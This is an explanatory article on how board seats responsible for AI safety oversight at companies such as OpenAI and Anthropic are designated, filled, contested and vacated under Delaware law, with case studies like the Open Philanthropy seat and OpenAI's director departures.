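# Keeping safety oversight intact when board seats change hands at AI companies

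## What a board seat is and how it carries safety oversight

A board of directors is the group with final legal authority over a company or charity. Its members hire and dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest decisions, and can be taken to court over how they use their powers. At a few of the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, some directors also check whether a system is safe enough to build or release. These directors eventually leave. They resign, lose a dispute, take a job that conflicts with the role, or reach the end of their term. Whoever takes the seat next has different contacts and knowledge, and sometimes different powers.

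The best-known turnover happened at OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with directors. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had dismissed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about AI safety, so the episode is not a clean test of safety oversight. It does show that directors can lose their own seats as a result of using their legal power to remove a chief executive. By June 2026, only one member of that board, Adam D'Angelo, still had a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

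### What directors do, and how they come and go

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a short account of how a US corporation is governed by default. The board selects and oversees the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and the leadership team hires and manages everybody else. Stockholders elect the directors and may remove them, and only stockholders may sue them. Companies often pay directors partly in shares. Anthropic concludes that these mechanisms all push directors towards stockholders' financial interests, and the special seats and trusts that AI companies have built are attempts to counter that pressure.

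Directors act together by voting, so a director acting alone cannot order an engineer to do anything or stop a product launch. A board seat gives its holder a vote, a place in the discussion and a right to see the company's records for purposes related to the role. Votes count only at a valid meeting, which needs a quorum, the minimum number of directors who must attend. In Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, the default quorum is a majority of the full board, and decisions pass by a majority of the directors present. On a board of seven, four directors can therefore hold a meeting, and three of them can bind the company.

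Boards hand much of their detailed work to committees, small groups of directors who deal with one subject, such as audits or executive pay. The document that sets up a committee determines whether it can make decisions or only recommend them, and how easily it can be abolished. If the board created the committee by an ordinary resolution, a later board can usually abolish it the same way.

A board observer attends meetings and receives the papers but has no vote, does not count towards the quorum and usually owes the company none of a director's legal duties. The same person can be a director on one board and an observer on another. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, is a full director of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, but an observer on the board of the business itself. He can join that board's discussions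 about a launch but cannot vote.

Directors commonly serve one-year terms, though some companies use staggered three-year terms. A seat can become vacant mid-term if a director resigns, dies or is removed. The remaining directors may generally fill the vacancy unless the charter (the founding document that a company files with the state) or the bylaws (its internal rules) provide otherwise. The new director may therefore join the board without any stockholder having voted for them.

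### Three ways to fill a seat

Each share normally carries one vote, so the largest shareholders decide the outcome. Many technology companies instead give founders a class of shares with extra votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Across all industries the proportion was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. At a company with this structure, one person can choose every director even though shareholders formally elect the board.

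In most US nonprofits, which have no shareholders, the sitting directors choose new directors. Lawyers call this a self-perpetuating board, and the OpenAI Foundation has one. Neither investors nor anyone else outside the board has a vote. A majority that cares about safety can keep recruiting people who share its concern for decades, but a majority that has stopped caring can also keep recruiting people who agree with it, and there is no outside electorate to correct it.

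In the remaining method, a company creates a special class of shares with little or no claim on its profits, attaches to it the right to elect some or all of the directors, and gives it to an outside body. At Anthropic the holder is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, whose Class T stock elects four of the seven directors. The trust began with one director out of five and was to gain a second and a third as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). At OpenAI the Foundation holds Class N shares, with which it appoints the directors of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. (Anthropic's Class N shares are ordinary shares without votes.) The Foundation has less control over removing directors than over appointing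 them. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast interview with the litigator Tyler Whitmer, the host points out that two-thirds of the company's other investors can also remove a director.

When special stock lets trustees appoint directors, someone must still choose the trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first ones, and trustees have elected their own successors since. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They influence decisions about models mainly by choosing some of the directors who oversee the executives who make those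 decisions.

### Whom a director serves

Anyone may propose a director, including an investor, a founder or a charity that made an early grant. Once appointed, the director owes the organisation two main duties. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the organisation's benefit, not their own or anyone else's. A director with a conflict of interest must disclose it and will often need to step out of the decision, which is called recusal. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, by reading the papers, asking questions and taking time to deliberate.

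Both duties are less demanding than they sound. Delaware courts generally find a breach of the duty of care only where directors were grossly negligent, and most large companies' charters spare directors from paying damages even then. The duty of loyalty covers more, because it requires directors to make an effort to find out what is going wrong. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because on the facts alleged the board had made no effort to set up a system for keeping itself informed about food safety. Directors normally meet this low standard if they set up a reporting system in good faith and respond to its warnings, even if the system misses a disaster.

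Directors owe these duties to the organisation, not to a sponsor, because they exercise power over other people's money and, in the case of AI, other people's safety. If each director served whoever had proposed them, board meetings would become negotiations between sponsors, and people without a sponsor would have nobody to represent them. A funder who proposes a safety-minded director may not tell that director how to vote and has no general right to the board's confidential papers. A chief executive who recruits a director has no more right to that director's obedience. Nobody can therefore secure safety oversight by installing a delegate, but those who create a seat can influence who fills it and can write safety into the purpose that every director must serve.

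Public benefit corporations (PBCs) and nonprofits change that purpose in different ways. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, lists three things its directors must balance: the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law largely lets directors decide how much weight to give each. It also leaves enforcement to stockholders. Whitmer explains that a bloc holding at least 2% of the shares could sue a PBC's directors for neglecting the mission, but a member of the public harmed by that neglect could not. Anthropic gives this lack of accountability to anyone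 but stockholders as its reason for adding a trust.

Nobody owns a nonprofit. Its directors owe their duty to its charitable mission, and the state attorney general enforces that duty. Since a restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI has consisted of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, that controls a public benefit corporation (PBC). The Foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most valuable work better than people can) benefits all of humanity. According to 80,000 Hours, the PBC's charter puts that mission ahead of profit only on questions of safety and security. On other questions, someone who sits on both boards must serve the mission as a Foundation director but balance it against investors' returns as a PBC director. In June 2026 every Foundation director except Kolter sat on both boards. Speaking to Stokel-Walker about directors with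 both roles, Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, said "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

### The five parts of oversight capacity

To oversee safety in practice, a board needs legal authority, enough votes, information, expertise, and independence from the people it oversees. Together these make up its oversight capacity. None can substitute for another. For example, a committee with every legal power still has no basis for acting if it doesn't have test results.

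Authority is the right to demand a change or to stop something. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, has written authority to halt the release of a model. The authority of Anthropic's board is less definite. Frazier did not recall seeing any explicit mandate for executives to defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model. A board can always replace the chief executive, but that is a drastic step when it only wants to delay a launch by a month.

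A director who cannot gather a majority cannot use authority that belongs to the whole board, and majorities depend on details that few outsiders notice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post based on the company's charter as it stood before the listing, found that the chief executive could break a tied vote. A tie was possible because one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May, leaving six directors.

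Directors get their information mostly through the executives they oversee. Formal rights can help. Anthropic must give its trust advance notice of certain major actions, and OpenAI's agreements with state attorneys general let the Foundation draw on the company's information and employees. But these rights only help if someone has time to use them. When Whitmer gave his interview, the SSC had four part-time volunteers and no permanent staff, and he thought leaving the work to them alone would be "a big failure mode".

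Expertise lets a director see that a reassuring test result came from a weak test. OpenAI gained some of this expertise in September 2026, when Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he hoped to provide expertise, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that Anthropic's trust has comparable expertise, because it looks to him like a body for good governance and not one for AI safety.

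Money, employment or gratitude can compromise a director's independence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which is supposed to hold the company to its mission. Stock exchange rules offer some protection by normally requiring a majority of independent directors, but Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies" such as Anthropic, in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors.

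An invented example shows how a board can lose one part of its oversight capacity, information, while keeping the other four. A company has seven directors and a bylaw that gives it sixty days to replace its safety director. The current one, an engineer who owns no shares, chairs a committee that can block releases. For three years, at her request, the head of testing has emailed her the raw results every Friday. She resigns in March. Within forty days the board elects a successor who is just as expert and independent, he takes over her vote and her committee, and the company's website again shows a full board. Nobody tells the head of testing to send the Friday email to the successor, so it keeps going to her. The successor receives only what the other directors receive, a two-page summary that executives prepare each quarter. In September he approves a model without seeing its worst test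 runs, which the summary left out.

### Who elects the boards of the main developers

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is now a division of his rocket company, SpaceX (PitchBook, 2026). SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two classes of shares. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their holders alone elect a majority of the board. Musk controls that class, and his combined holdings also let him control the election of the remaining directors. He is also chief executive and chairman, and AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) put his share of the votes at the June listing above 82%. SpaceX, too, is a controlled company and intends to use the exemptions. Founders also hold high-vote shares at Meta and at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind.

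| Company | Who elects the board that governs its AI work | Written safety role on a board, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC; the Foundation's own directors choose their successors | Yes: the SSC, on the Foundation's board |
| Anthropic | The LTBT elects four of seven directors; the co-founders' special share, with 50.1% of the general vote, decides the other three | No safety seat or committee confirmed; the trust is meant to have expertise in AI safety |
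| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin held just over half of the votes in 2025 | None confirmed |
| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg held about three-fifths of the votes in 2025 | None confirmed |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Shareholders; Elon Musk can decide the election of every director | None confirmed |

"None confirmed" does not rule out board oversight of AI safety, because a general audit or risk committee may cover it under a broader heading. Readers can check the committee's charter, which listed companies usually publish. The entries in the middle column are more certain and probably matter more. At SpaceX and Meta, one man has enough votes to decide who succeeds any departing director, and at Alphabet two men do if they agree. A safety director at any of the three would serve with the consent of these controlling shareholders, whatever the charter said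 about the role.

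## Finding out who controls a seat

At SpaceX or Meta, counting shares is enough to show who will choose the next director. At other companies, "the funder's seat" or "the investor's seat" may rest on anything from a clause in the charter to an unwritten assumption. The difference matters mainly when the first holder leaves and somebody has to name a successor, because until then the holder attends the same meetings and has the same vote either way.

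A board seat is designated if a charter, bylaw or contract lets a named party fill it. It is informally owned if people treat it as belonging to a funder, investor or group, but no document lets that party name the next holder. The way to tell is to check the documents in order, starting with the hardest to change, until one settles the question. The rules below come from Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic both incorporated.

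| Basis of the claim, strongest first | Who can enforce it | Does it outlast the first holder? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charter gives a class of stock the vote for the seat | The holders of that class | Yes, and removing the right normally takes the class's own consent |
| Bylaw lets a named party fill the seat | That party, while the bylaw stands | Yes, until whoever controls the bylaws repeals it |
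| Shareholder or voting agreement | Those who signed it | Usually, until the agreement ends |
| Condition of a grant | The funder, mainly by withholding money it has not yet paid | Only if the agreement covers successors |
| Custom | Nobody | Only while the people who elect directors go along with it |

### Rights in charters and bylaws

Section 141 of the Delaware General Corporation Law allows a charter to give one class of stock the power to elect one or more directors. Under the same section, stockholders can ordinarily remove a director by majority vote without giving a reason, but if one class elected the director, only that class can do so. The stockholders as a whole may still be able to remove the director for cause, such as fraud.

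By default, section 223 lets the remaining directors fill an empty seat, even if there are too few of them to form a quorum. If a class of stock elects several directors, only the directors it elected may choose the replacement for one of them. A class that elects only one director has none left to choose a replacement, so its holders have to vote again.

A charter right of this kind protects a number of seats, not a share of the votes. A class that elects one of five directors has a fifth of the board's votes. If the other directors enlarge the board to nine, the class keeps its seat but has only a ninth of the votes. Anyone assessing a seat should therefore find out who can change the size of the board.

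A bylaw right works the same way from day to day but is easier to take away. Stockholders can amend the bylaws, and most charters let the board amend them too. At a nonprofit without members, the directors are usually the only people who can amend the bylaws, so a majority that no longer wants a funder's nominee may be able to repeal the funder's right at its next meeting. The funder can prevent this by insisting on a clause that requires its consent to any change. The amendment clause is usually near the end of the bylaws and is worth reading before relying on any other provision.

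### Agreements among shareholders

Venture capital investors commonly get their seats through a voting agreement. The founders and investors promise to vote their shares for whomever the lead investor nominates, to remove that director only at the investor's request, and to fill a vacancy with the investor's next choice. A court can order a signatory to vote as promised. The investor keeps control of the seat when the director changes, but the agreement usually ends when the company lists on a stock exchange, and it may also end when the investor's stake falls below a stated size.

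A company can also make its own promises to a shareholder, and Delaware has recently changed the law on these. The investment bank Moelis & Company had an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, that required his prior approval for eighteen categories of decision and gave him rights over the make-up of the board. A pension fund that owned shares sued, and in February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery held much of the agreement invalid because section 141 leaves the management of a company to its board unless the charter provides otherwise. The court let Ken Moelis keep his right to name candidates and have the company nominate them, but it struck down the company's promises to recommend his candidates to stockholders, fill vacancies with his choices and give his candidates places on committees.

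The Delaware legislature responded within months by passing Section 122(18), which took effect in August 2024 and lets a company make contracts of this kind with current or prospective stockholders without putting the terms in its charter. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court also reversed the Moelis ruling because the fund had sued too late. A shareholder's contractual claim to a seat is now stronger than it was in early 2024, though the contract still cannot contradict the charter and the directors still owe their usual duties. The change can make it harder for outsiders to find out who controls a seat, because anyone can get a copy of a company's charter from the state, but a private company may keep a shareholder agreement confidential.

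### Grants and custom

Donors to a nonprofit own no stock in it, so neither a class vote nor section 122(18) normally helps them. They can make a director's appointment a condition of the grant and withhold the next instalment if the nonprofit breaks that condition. Once they have paid in full, they have much less leverage. They might sue for breach of contract, but judges are reluctant to order directors to elect someone the directors think is wrong for the mission. The state attorney general generally enforces a charity's duties, so donors who want to enforce them personally have to reserve that right in writing.

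Elon Musk's case against OpenAI shows how little a donor may have in writing. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it much of its early money, sued over its move away from a purely nonprofit structure. *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that he acknowledged in court that no contract had set the terms of his donation. He had relied on the corporate charter and his understanding of the founding mission. The jury rejected his suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about OpenAI's structure, not a board seat, but a donor who claimed a seat based on conversations would also have no contract to rely on.

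Custom is the weakest basis for control of a seat, ranking below grants. A board may replace one person from a funder's circle with another, perhaps several times, until everybody calls it the funder's seat, but nobody can enforce that expectation.

### The Open Philanthropy seat at OpenAI

The best-documented example of a disputed safety seat began with a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread evenly over three years. The funder, Open Philanthropy (2017), gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and is now called Coefficient Giving. OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, had asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join the board and, "jointly with one other Board member, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work". He planned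 to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the research it funded. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, published the same terms.

Open Philanthropy's claim to a seat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit seems to have rested on its grant alone. The nonprofit had no stockholders who could hold a class vote or sign a voting agreement, and its sitting directors elected new ones. No charter or bylaw provision in Open Philanthropy's favour has come to light. Open Philanthropy's page explaining the grant contains a commitment about Karnofsky by name, but no provision for replacing him if he left or for what would happen to the seat once the money ran out.

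The page summarizes the reasoning for the grant, so the agreement itself could contain terms that the page leaves out. But it would be strange to omit a lasting right to a seat. The page covers the payment schedule, the plans for yearly reviews and a fuller review before any renewal, and even Karnofsky's engagement to the sister of an OpenAI researcher. OpenAI's staff checked the page before publication. The whole argument for the unusually large grant was the partnership, and a permanent seat would have strengthened that argument.

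Three years of payments from 2017 would have ended in about 2020, but Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021. If the published terms were complete, no grant condition secured his seat for roughly the last year, and he kept it because his fellow directors were content to have him.

Karnofsky stepped down in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic, a direct competitor. His successor was Helen Toner, who had once reported to him at Open Philanthropy, according to Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. He reportedly invited her to take his place. She worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group that Open Philanthropy had helped start with $55 million. But when OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment that September, it gave her expertise in AI policy and strategy as the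 reason and mentioned Open Philanthropy only as a former employer.

When Toner's name replaced Karnofsky's on OpenAI's website, one forum commenter reasoned that Open Philanthropy had bought a seat and could fill it as it saw fit. Other commenters later wrote that no formal Open Philanthropy seat had existed since Karnofsky left, or that the arrangement had never bound future boards and had lasted only as long as the current members allowed. These are guesses by interested outsiders, none of whom cited a clause about succession.

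Karnofsky provides the best evidence for the view that Open Philanthropy bought a seat. He told the podcaster Patel, in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, that part of the grant was "getting a board seat for Open Philanthropy for a few years". On this account, the seat belonged to the organisation rather than to him. The choice of Toner, a former employee, to succeed him also fits this view. But the few years he described had probably ended by the time she joined the board, and she had already left Open Philanthropy's staff.

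Alternatively, OpenAI may have appointed Karnofsky personally as part of a deal, and later appointed Toner personally because she was well qualified and he vouched for her. This would explain why the published terms name him and don't mention a successor. It is harder to reconcile with his remark to Patel, unless he was speaking loosely, as people do about board seats.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because both are compatible with a grant that secured one appointment for a limited time and a departing director who had enough goodwill to influence the choice of the next. Open Philanthropy had no right to choose Toner's successor under either account. By 2021 at the latest, the seat was informally owned.

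Toner left after the board tried and failed to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. In the posts announcing her resignation, Toner (2023) wished the best to "the incoming board of Adam, Bret and Larry". These were Adam D'Angelo, who stayed on, the software executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Open Philanthropy is not known to have helped choose the new directors or to have claimed a role in choosing them. Three more outsiders joined in March 2024, all experienced executives and none a specialist in AI safety. The influence that had passed from Karnofsky to Toner depended on directors who wanted it to continue, and most of them had gone.

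If OpenAI's charter had made Open Philanthropy a member of the nonprofit with the power to elect one director, only Open Philanthropy could have filled the vacancy Toner left, however much the new majority disliked its choice. Its nominee would have had only one vote, but someone with a background in AI safety would have been on the board while OpenAI rebuilt it.

The episode also shows why personal connections should not be mistaken for control of a seat. Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers in 2017 and shared a house with Karnofsky at the time, as Open Philanthropy disclosed. Such connections may help an outsider understand how a director thinks, but Christiano's appointment did not give the funder its old seat back. The Foundation's board, not Open Philanthropy, will choose his successor.

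### Shivon Zilis and the idea of a delegate

Shivon Zilis, another OpenAI director with a link to a powerful outsider, was connected to Musk, who had left the board in February 2018. She had advised OpenAI since 2016 and also worked for Musk's companies. She sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023, and she and Musk have four children. Her testimony in the 2026 trial is evidence on whether he controlled her seat in any sense.

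There is evidence of a connection between Shivon Zilis and Musk. Local News Matters (2026) reported from the courtroom that in 2018, after Musk left OpenAI, she asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly" with the company to keep information flowing or begin to distance herself, and he preferred that she stay close. KEYT, a Californian television station, quotes another message from that year in which she asked him for advice on "how to do right by you". Musk replied that he also planned to try to recruit several OpenAI employees to Tesla. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he kept learning about OpenAI's decisions through her, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

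These messages were sent about two years before she became a director. They show why Musk might have wanted her on the board, but not that he put her there or told her what to do. Zilis testified that Altman invited her to join and that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk once she was on the board. In July 2022, when a news outlet was about to reveal that Musk was the father of her children, she told Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The board considered whether she should stay and decided she could. According to KEYT, Brockman explained the decision by saying that she had described the relationship as platonic.

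Her voting record counts against the idea that she was Musk's delegate. In 2023 she voted for Microsoft's $10 billion investment agreement, which Musk treated in his lawsuit as a key part of OpenAI's alleged wrongdoing, according to Local News Matters. This is only one vote, and Musk's objections may have hardened later, but it would have been odd for a director acting on his behalf to support the deal.

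Shivon Zilis left OpenAI's board when Elon Musk began building a rival, xAI. *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026) quotes a text in which she told a friend that "there is nothing to be done". Musk did not name a replacement and had no right to. Zilis held an ordinary seat but had a serious conflict of interest.

In court she said her allegiance was to "the best outcome for AI for humanity", which is close to what the law required of a director of OpenAI's nonprofit. In legal terms, a constituency director is someone whom a particular shareholder or group has put on a board. E. Norman Veasey, a former chief justice of Delaware, and Christine Di Guglielmo conclude in *How Many Masters Can a Director Serve?* (2008) that such directors owe the usual duty to the whole corporation, even when the sponsor has a clear contractual right to the seat.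 Difficulties arise when the sponsor wants confidential information, or when its interests and the company's diverge.

Martin Gelter and Geneviève Helleringer compare several countries in *Lift Not the Painted Veil!* (2015) and are less comfortable with this answer. They see a contradiction in company law, which gives every director the same duty but lets investors, employees and other groups choose directors because each group wants somebody sympathetic to its interests. Both articles analyse legal rules and cases, so a funder cannot learn from them how often its nominee will vote as it hopes.

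In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery stated that when everyone understands a director to be acting as a stockholder's representative, the stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. An openly designated seat can therefore give a sponsor access to board papers as well as the power to choose a director. A director's friend or former employer has no such right to the papers, and a director who passes them on to one may be breaching the duty of loyalty. The open arrangement has some merit for safety oversight, because the other directors at least know where the papers are going.

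### Microsoft's observer and DeepMind's ethics board

Large investments do not automatically bring board seats. By late 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the nonprofit's board. When the new board formed that November, OpenAI let Microsoft send an observer. Microsoft gave up the position in July 2024, writing that the new board had made enough progress that an observer was unnecessary. Competition regulators in Europe, Britain and the United States were examining the partnership at the time, which may have been the bigger reason. OpenAI then decided to have no observers and to brief its main partners in other ways.

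The arrangement had lasted about eight months. An observer does not count towards a quorum or a majority, so the board could lose one and still act as before. For the same reason, an observer is a poor substitute for a safety director.

When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in January 2014, DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale, and Google agreed. The journalist Hal Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google: the battle to control artificial intelligence* (2019) that the parties had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It would put DeepMind's core technology under this board's control if the laboratory ever built artificial general intelligence, a much larger power than a vote on a company's board. Yet Google never published a list of the members, and outsiders could not tell who chose them or whether they met. The Wall Street Journal reported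 in 2021 that Google had ended years of talks in which DeepMind sought a more independent legal structure.

This promise was apparently in writing, so it ranks above custom, but few people were in a position to enforce it. After the sale, Google owned the whole company, and the founders who had extracted the promise would have had to take their own employer to court to enforce it. A buyer's promise of oversight is worth more if somebody outside the merged company can sue over it and has the money to do so.

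### How startup seats change hands

AI companies raise money repeatedly, and each round gives new investors a chance to renegotiate who sits on the board. Michael Ewens and Nadya Malenko studied this process in thousands of American startups with venture capital backing in *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* (2020). Founders usually control the board at first. After its second round of financing, the typical startup adds an independent director, who is aligned with neither the founders nor the investors. Neither side has a majority by then, so the independent director can break ties. Investors gain control in later rounds, and independent directors become mainly advisers.

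A board might have two founders, two investors and one independent director who specialises in safety. If the founders want to release a model and the investors want to wait, she casts the deciding vote. After two more funding rounds, the board has two founders, four investors and the same independent director. She still has her seat, but the four investors can now outvote the other three directors, so they no longer need to persuade her.

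Ewens and Malenko studied ordinary startups, where founders and investors mostly disagree about money and management. On safety, the two sides may well agree with each other and disagree with the independent director, who would then be outvoted at every stage. Their evidence applies more directly to timing. A safety seat that a startup creates early will probably be renegotiated within a few years, and new investors may ask for changes to the charter or voting agreement that the seat depends on. The seat's sponsor should find out beforehand whether those changes need its consent.

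### Questions to ask about any seat

1. Does a charter, bylaw or contract let a named party fill the seat? If it does, the seat is designated. If people only speak as though it does, the seat is informally owned, and whoever normally elects directors will choose the next one.
2. Does the right belong to an organisation, a class of stock or a single person? A promise to appoint one named individual is used up when that individual leaves.
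3. Who fills the seat if it becomes vacant in the middle of a term?
4. Who can remove the holder without giving a reason?
5. Who can amend or cancel the document, and does anything end it automatically, such as a stock market listing or the last payment of a grant?
6. Who could go to court over the right, and would they still be willing to once the deal is done?
7. Does the holder have a vote? A person who can only attend and speak is an observer.
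8. Does the document require the holder to oversee safety and to be qualified for it? Only then is it a reserved safety seat. Otherwise the party that controls the seat may replace an expert on AI safety with a specialist in mergers.

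## Handling a director's departure

A director who oversees safety may invest in a rival, fall out with the chief executive or accept a government job. She can then recuse herself from the affected decisions, take leave, resign with or without giving reasons, or stay until someone replaces her. How much oversight the board can still provide depends on which she chooses.

| Choice | Authority | Votes | Information | Expertise | Independence |
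| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recuse | Board keeps it | Hers is lost on the conflicted subject | She stops seeing papers on that subject | Lost on that subject | Protected |
| Take leave | Board keeps it, but her committee work stops | Hers is lost, and nobody can fill the seat | Her contacts go quiet | Absent | Conflict remains |
| Resign quietly | A committee may lose its chair | Hers is lost until the board fills the seat | What she knows leaves with her | Lost | Her conflict ends |
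| Resign with reasons | As above | As above | Outsiders and colleagues learn something | Lost | Her conflict ends, and the others face scrutiny |
| Stay until a successor arrives | Kept | Kept | She can hand it over | Kept, perhaps with an overlap | Weak if a conflict is why she is leaving |

Recusal suits a narrow conflict. If a director's brother works for a chip supplier, she can leave the room when the board discusses chips and still vote on releasing a model. If she has invested in a rival AI developer, most safety papers will contain something the rival would like to know, so recusal will leave her little to do. Apple had this problem with Eric Schmidt, who sat on its board while running Google. When he left in 2009, Apple said that Google was entering more of Apple's core businesses and that he would have to sit out more and more of its board meetings.

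Sometimes a director can recuse herself in her other job instead of on the board. When Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, he kept his post as an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that evaluates advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in his government role he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. This lets him participate fully in OpenAI's safety committee, but the government loses his help with work he used to do.

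Leave is usually the worst choice for an absence longer than a short illness. Delaware law gives a director on leave no special status. She still holds the seat and counts when the board calculates its quorum, but she cannot vote by proxy, and the other directors cannot replace her because the seat isn't vacant.

A Delaware director may resign at any time by giving notice, without the other directors' consent. The resignation can take effect immediately or at a later date or event, such as the election of a successor. If it takes effect later, section 223 of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets her vote on who will fill the seat, unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. She loses that vote if she resigns immediately. A director with no serious conflict should therefore normally make her resignation effective later, with a final deadline so that the board has a reason to hurry.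 A director with a serious conflict can do the same and recuse herself in the meantime, including from the vote on her successor if the conflict affects it.

Leaving at once can also bring a lawsuit. *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, by Eckstein and Granov, describes two Delaware cases from 2013. At Puda Coal, three independent directors resigned after learning that the chairman had taken most of the company's assets, and their departure left him as the only director. At Fuqi, directors resigned after management failed to fund their investigation. In both cases the court refused to dismiss shareholders' claims that the directors had breached their duties. These were early rulings, not findings of liability, and both cases concerned money. Still, a director who discovers that executives are hiding dangerous test results would be unwise to assume that resigning ends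 her responsibility.

The law firm Perkins Coie (2024) advises directors who disagree with strategy to keep asking whether they are still effective or have become constant dissenters. If they decide to leave, it recommends a clear and amicable exit. That is sensible advice for protecting the company and the director's career, but outsiders learn the least about safety from an amicable exit.

### Departures from OpenAI's board

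OpenAI's board has lost directors to business conflicts, politics, scandal, an internal fight and a job at OpenAI itself. OpenAI did not match new directors to particular vacancies, so the last column of the table shows the time until the next new director joined.

| Director | Left | Stated reason | Time until a new director joined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reid Hoffman | March 2023 | Conflicts with AI companies he was backing | Nearly nine months |
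| Shivon Zilis | March 2023 | No public statement known; Elon Musk was starting a rival | About eight months |
| Will Hurd | July 2023 | His campaign for US president | About four months |
| Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner | November 2023 | The dispute over Altman's dismissal | Days for the first two newcomers; Altman rejoined in March 2024 |
| Fidji Simo | 2025 | Became OpenAI's chief executive of applications | Roughly a year |
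| Larry Summers | November 2025 | His withdrawal from public roles over his emails with Jeffrey Epstein | Seven to eight months |

OpenAI did not replace any of the three directors who left before the crisis of November 2023 until it was over, so fewer votes were needed to dismiss Altman. After Summers left, OpenAI again took more than half a year to add anyone. *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (Metz, 2025) quotes a company statement that thanked him and gave no plan for replacing him. In June 2026 Inside Philanthropy still counted eight directors, one fewer than before he left. The OpenAI Foundation then added David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY and was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs. Neither is a specialist in AI safety, but Summers wasn't either, so the board had not lost any safety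 expertise when he left.

A director's stated reasons for leaving can omit a good deal. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman announced that he was leaving OpenAI's board because his venture capital firm, Greylock, was funding companies that paid for OpenAI's tools. He had also co-founded Inflection AI, which was working on similar technology. He wanted to "proactively put to rest any downstream potential issues" and said OpenAI had avoided conflicts so far, according to Malay Mail (2023). But Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the situation, that Altman had asked him to leave and was adamant about it.

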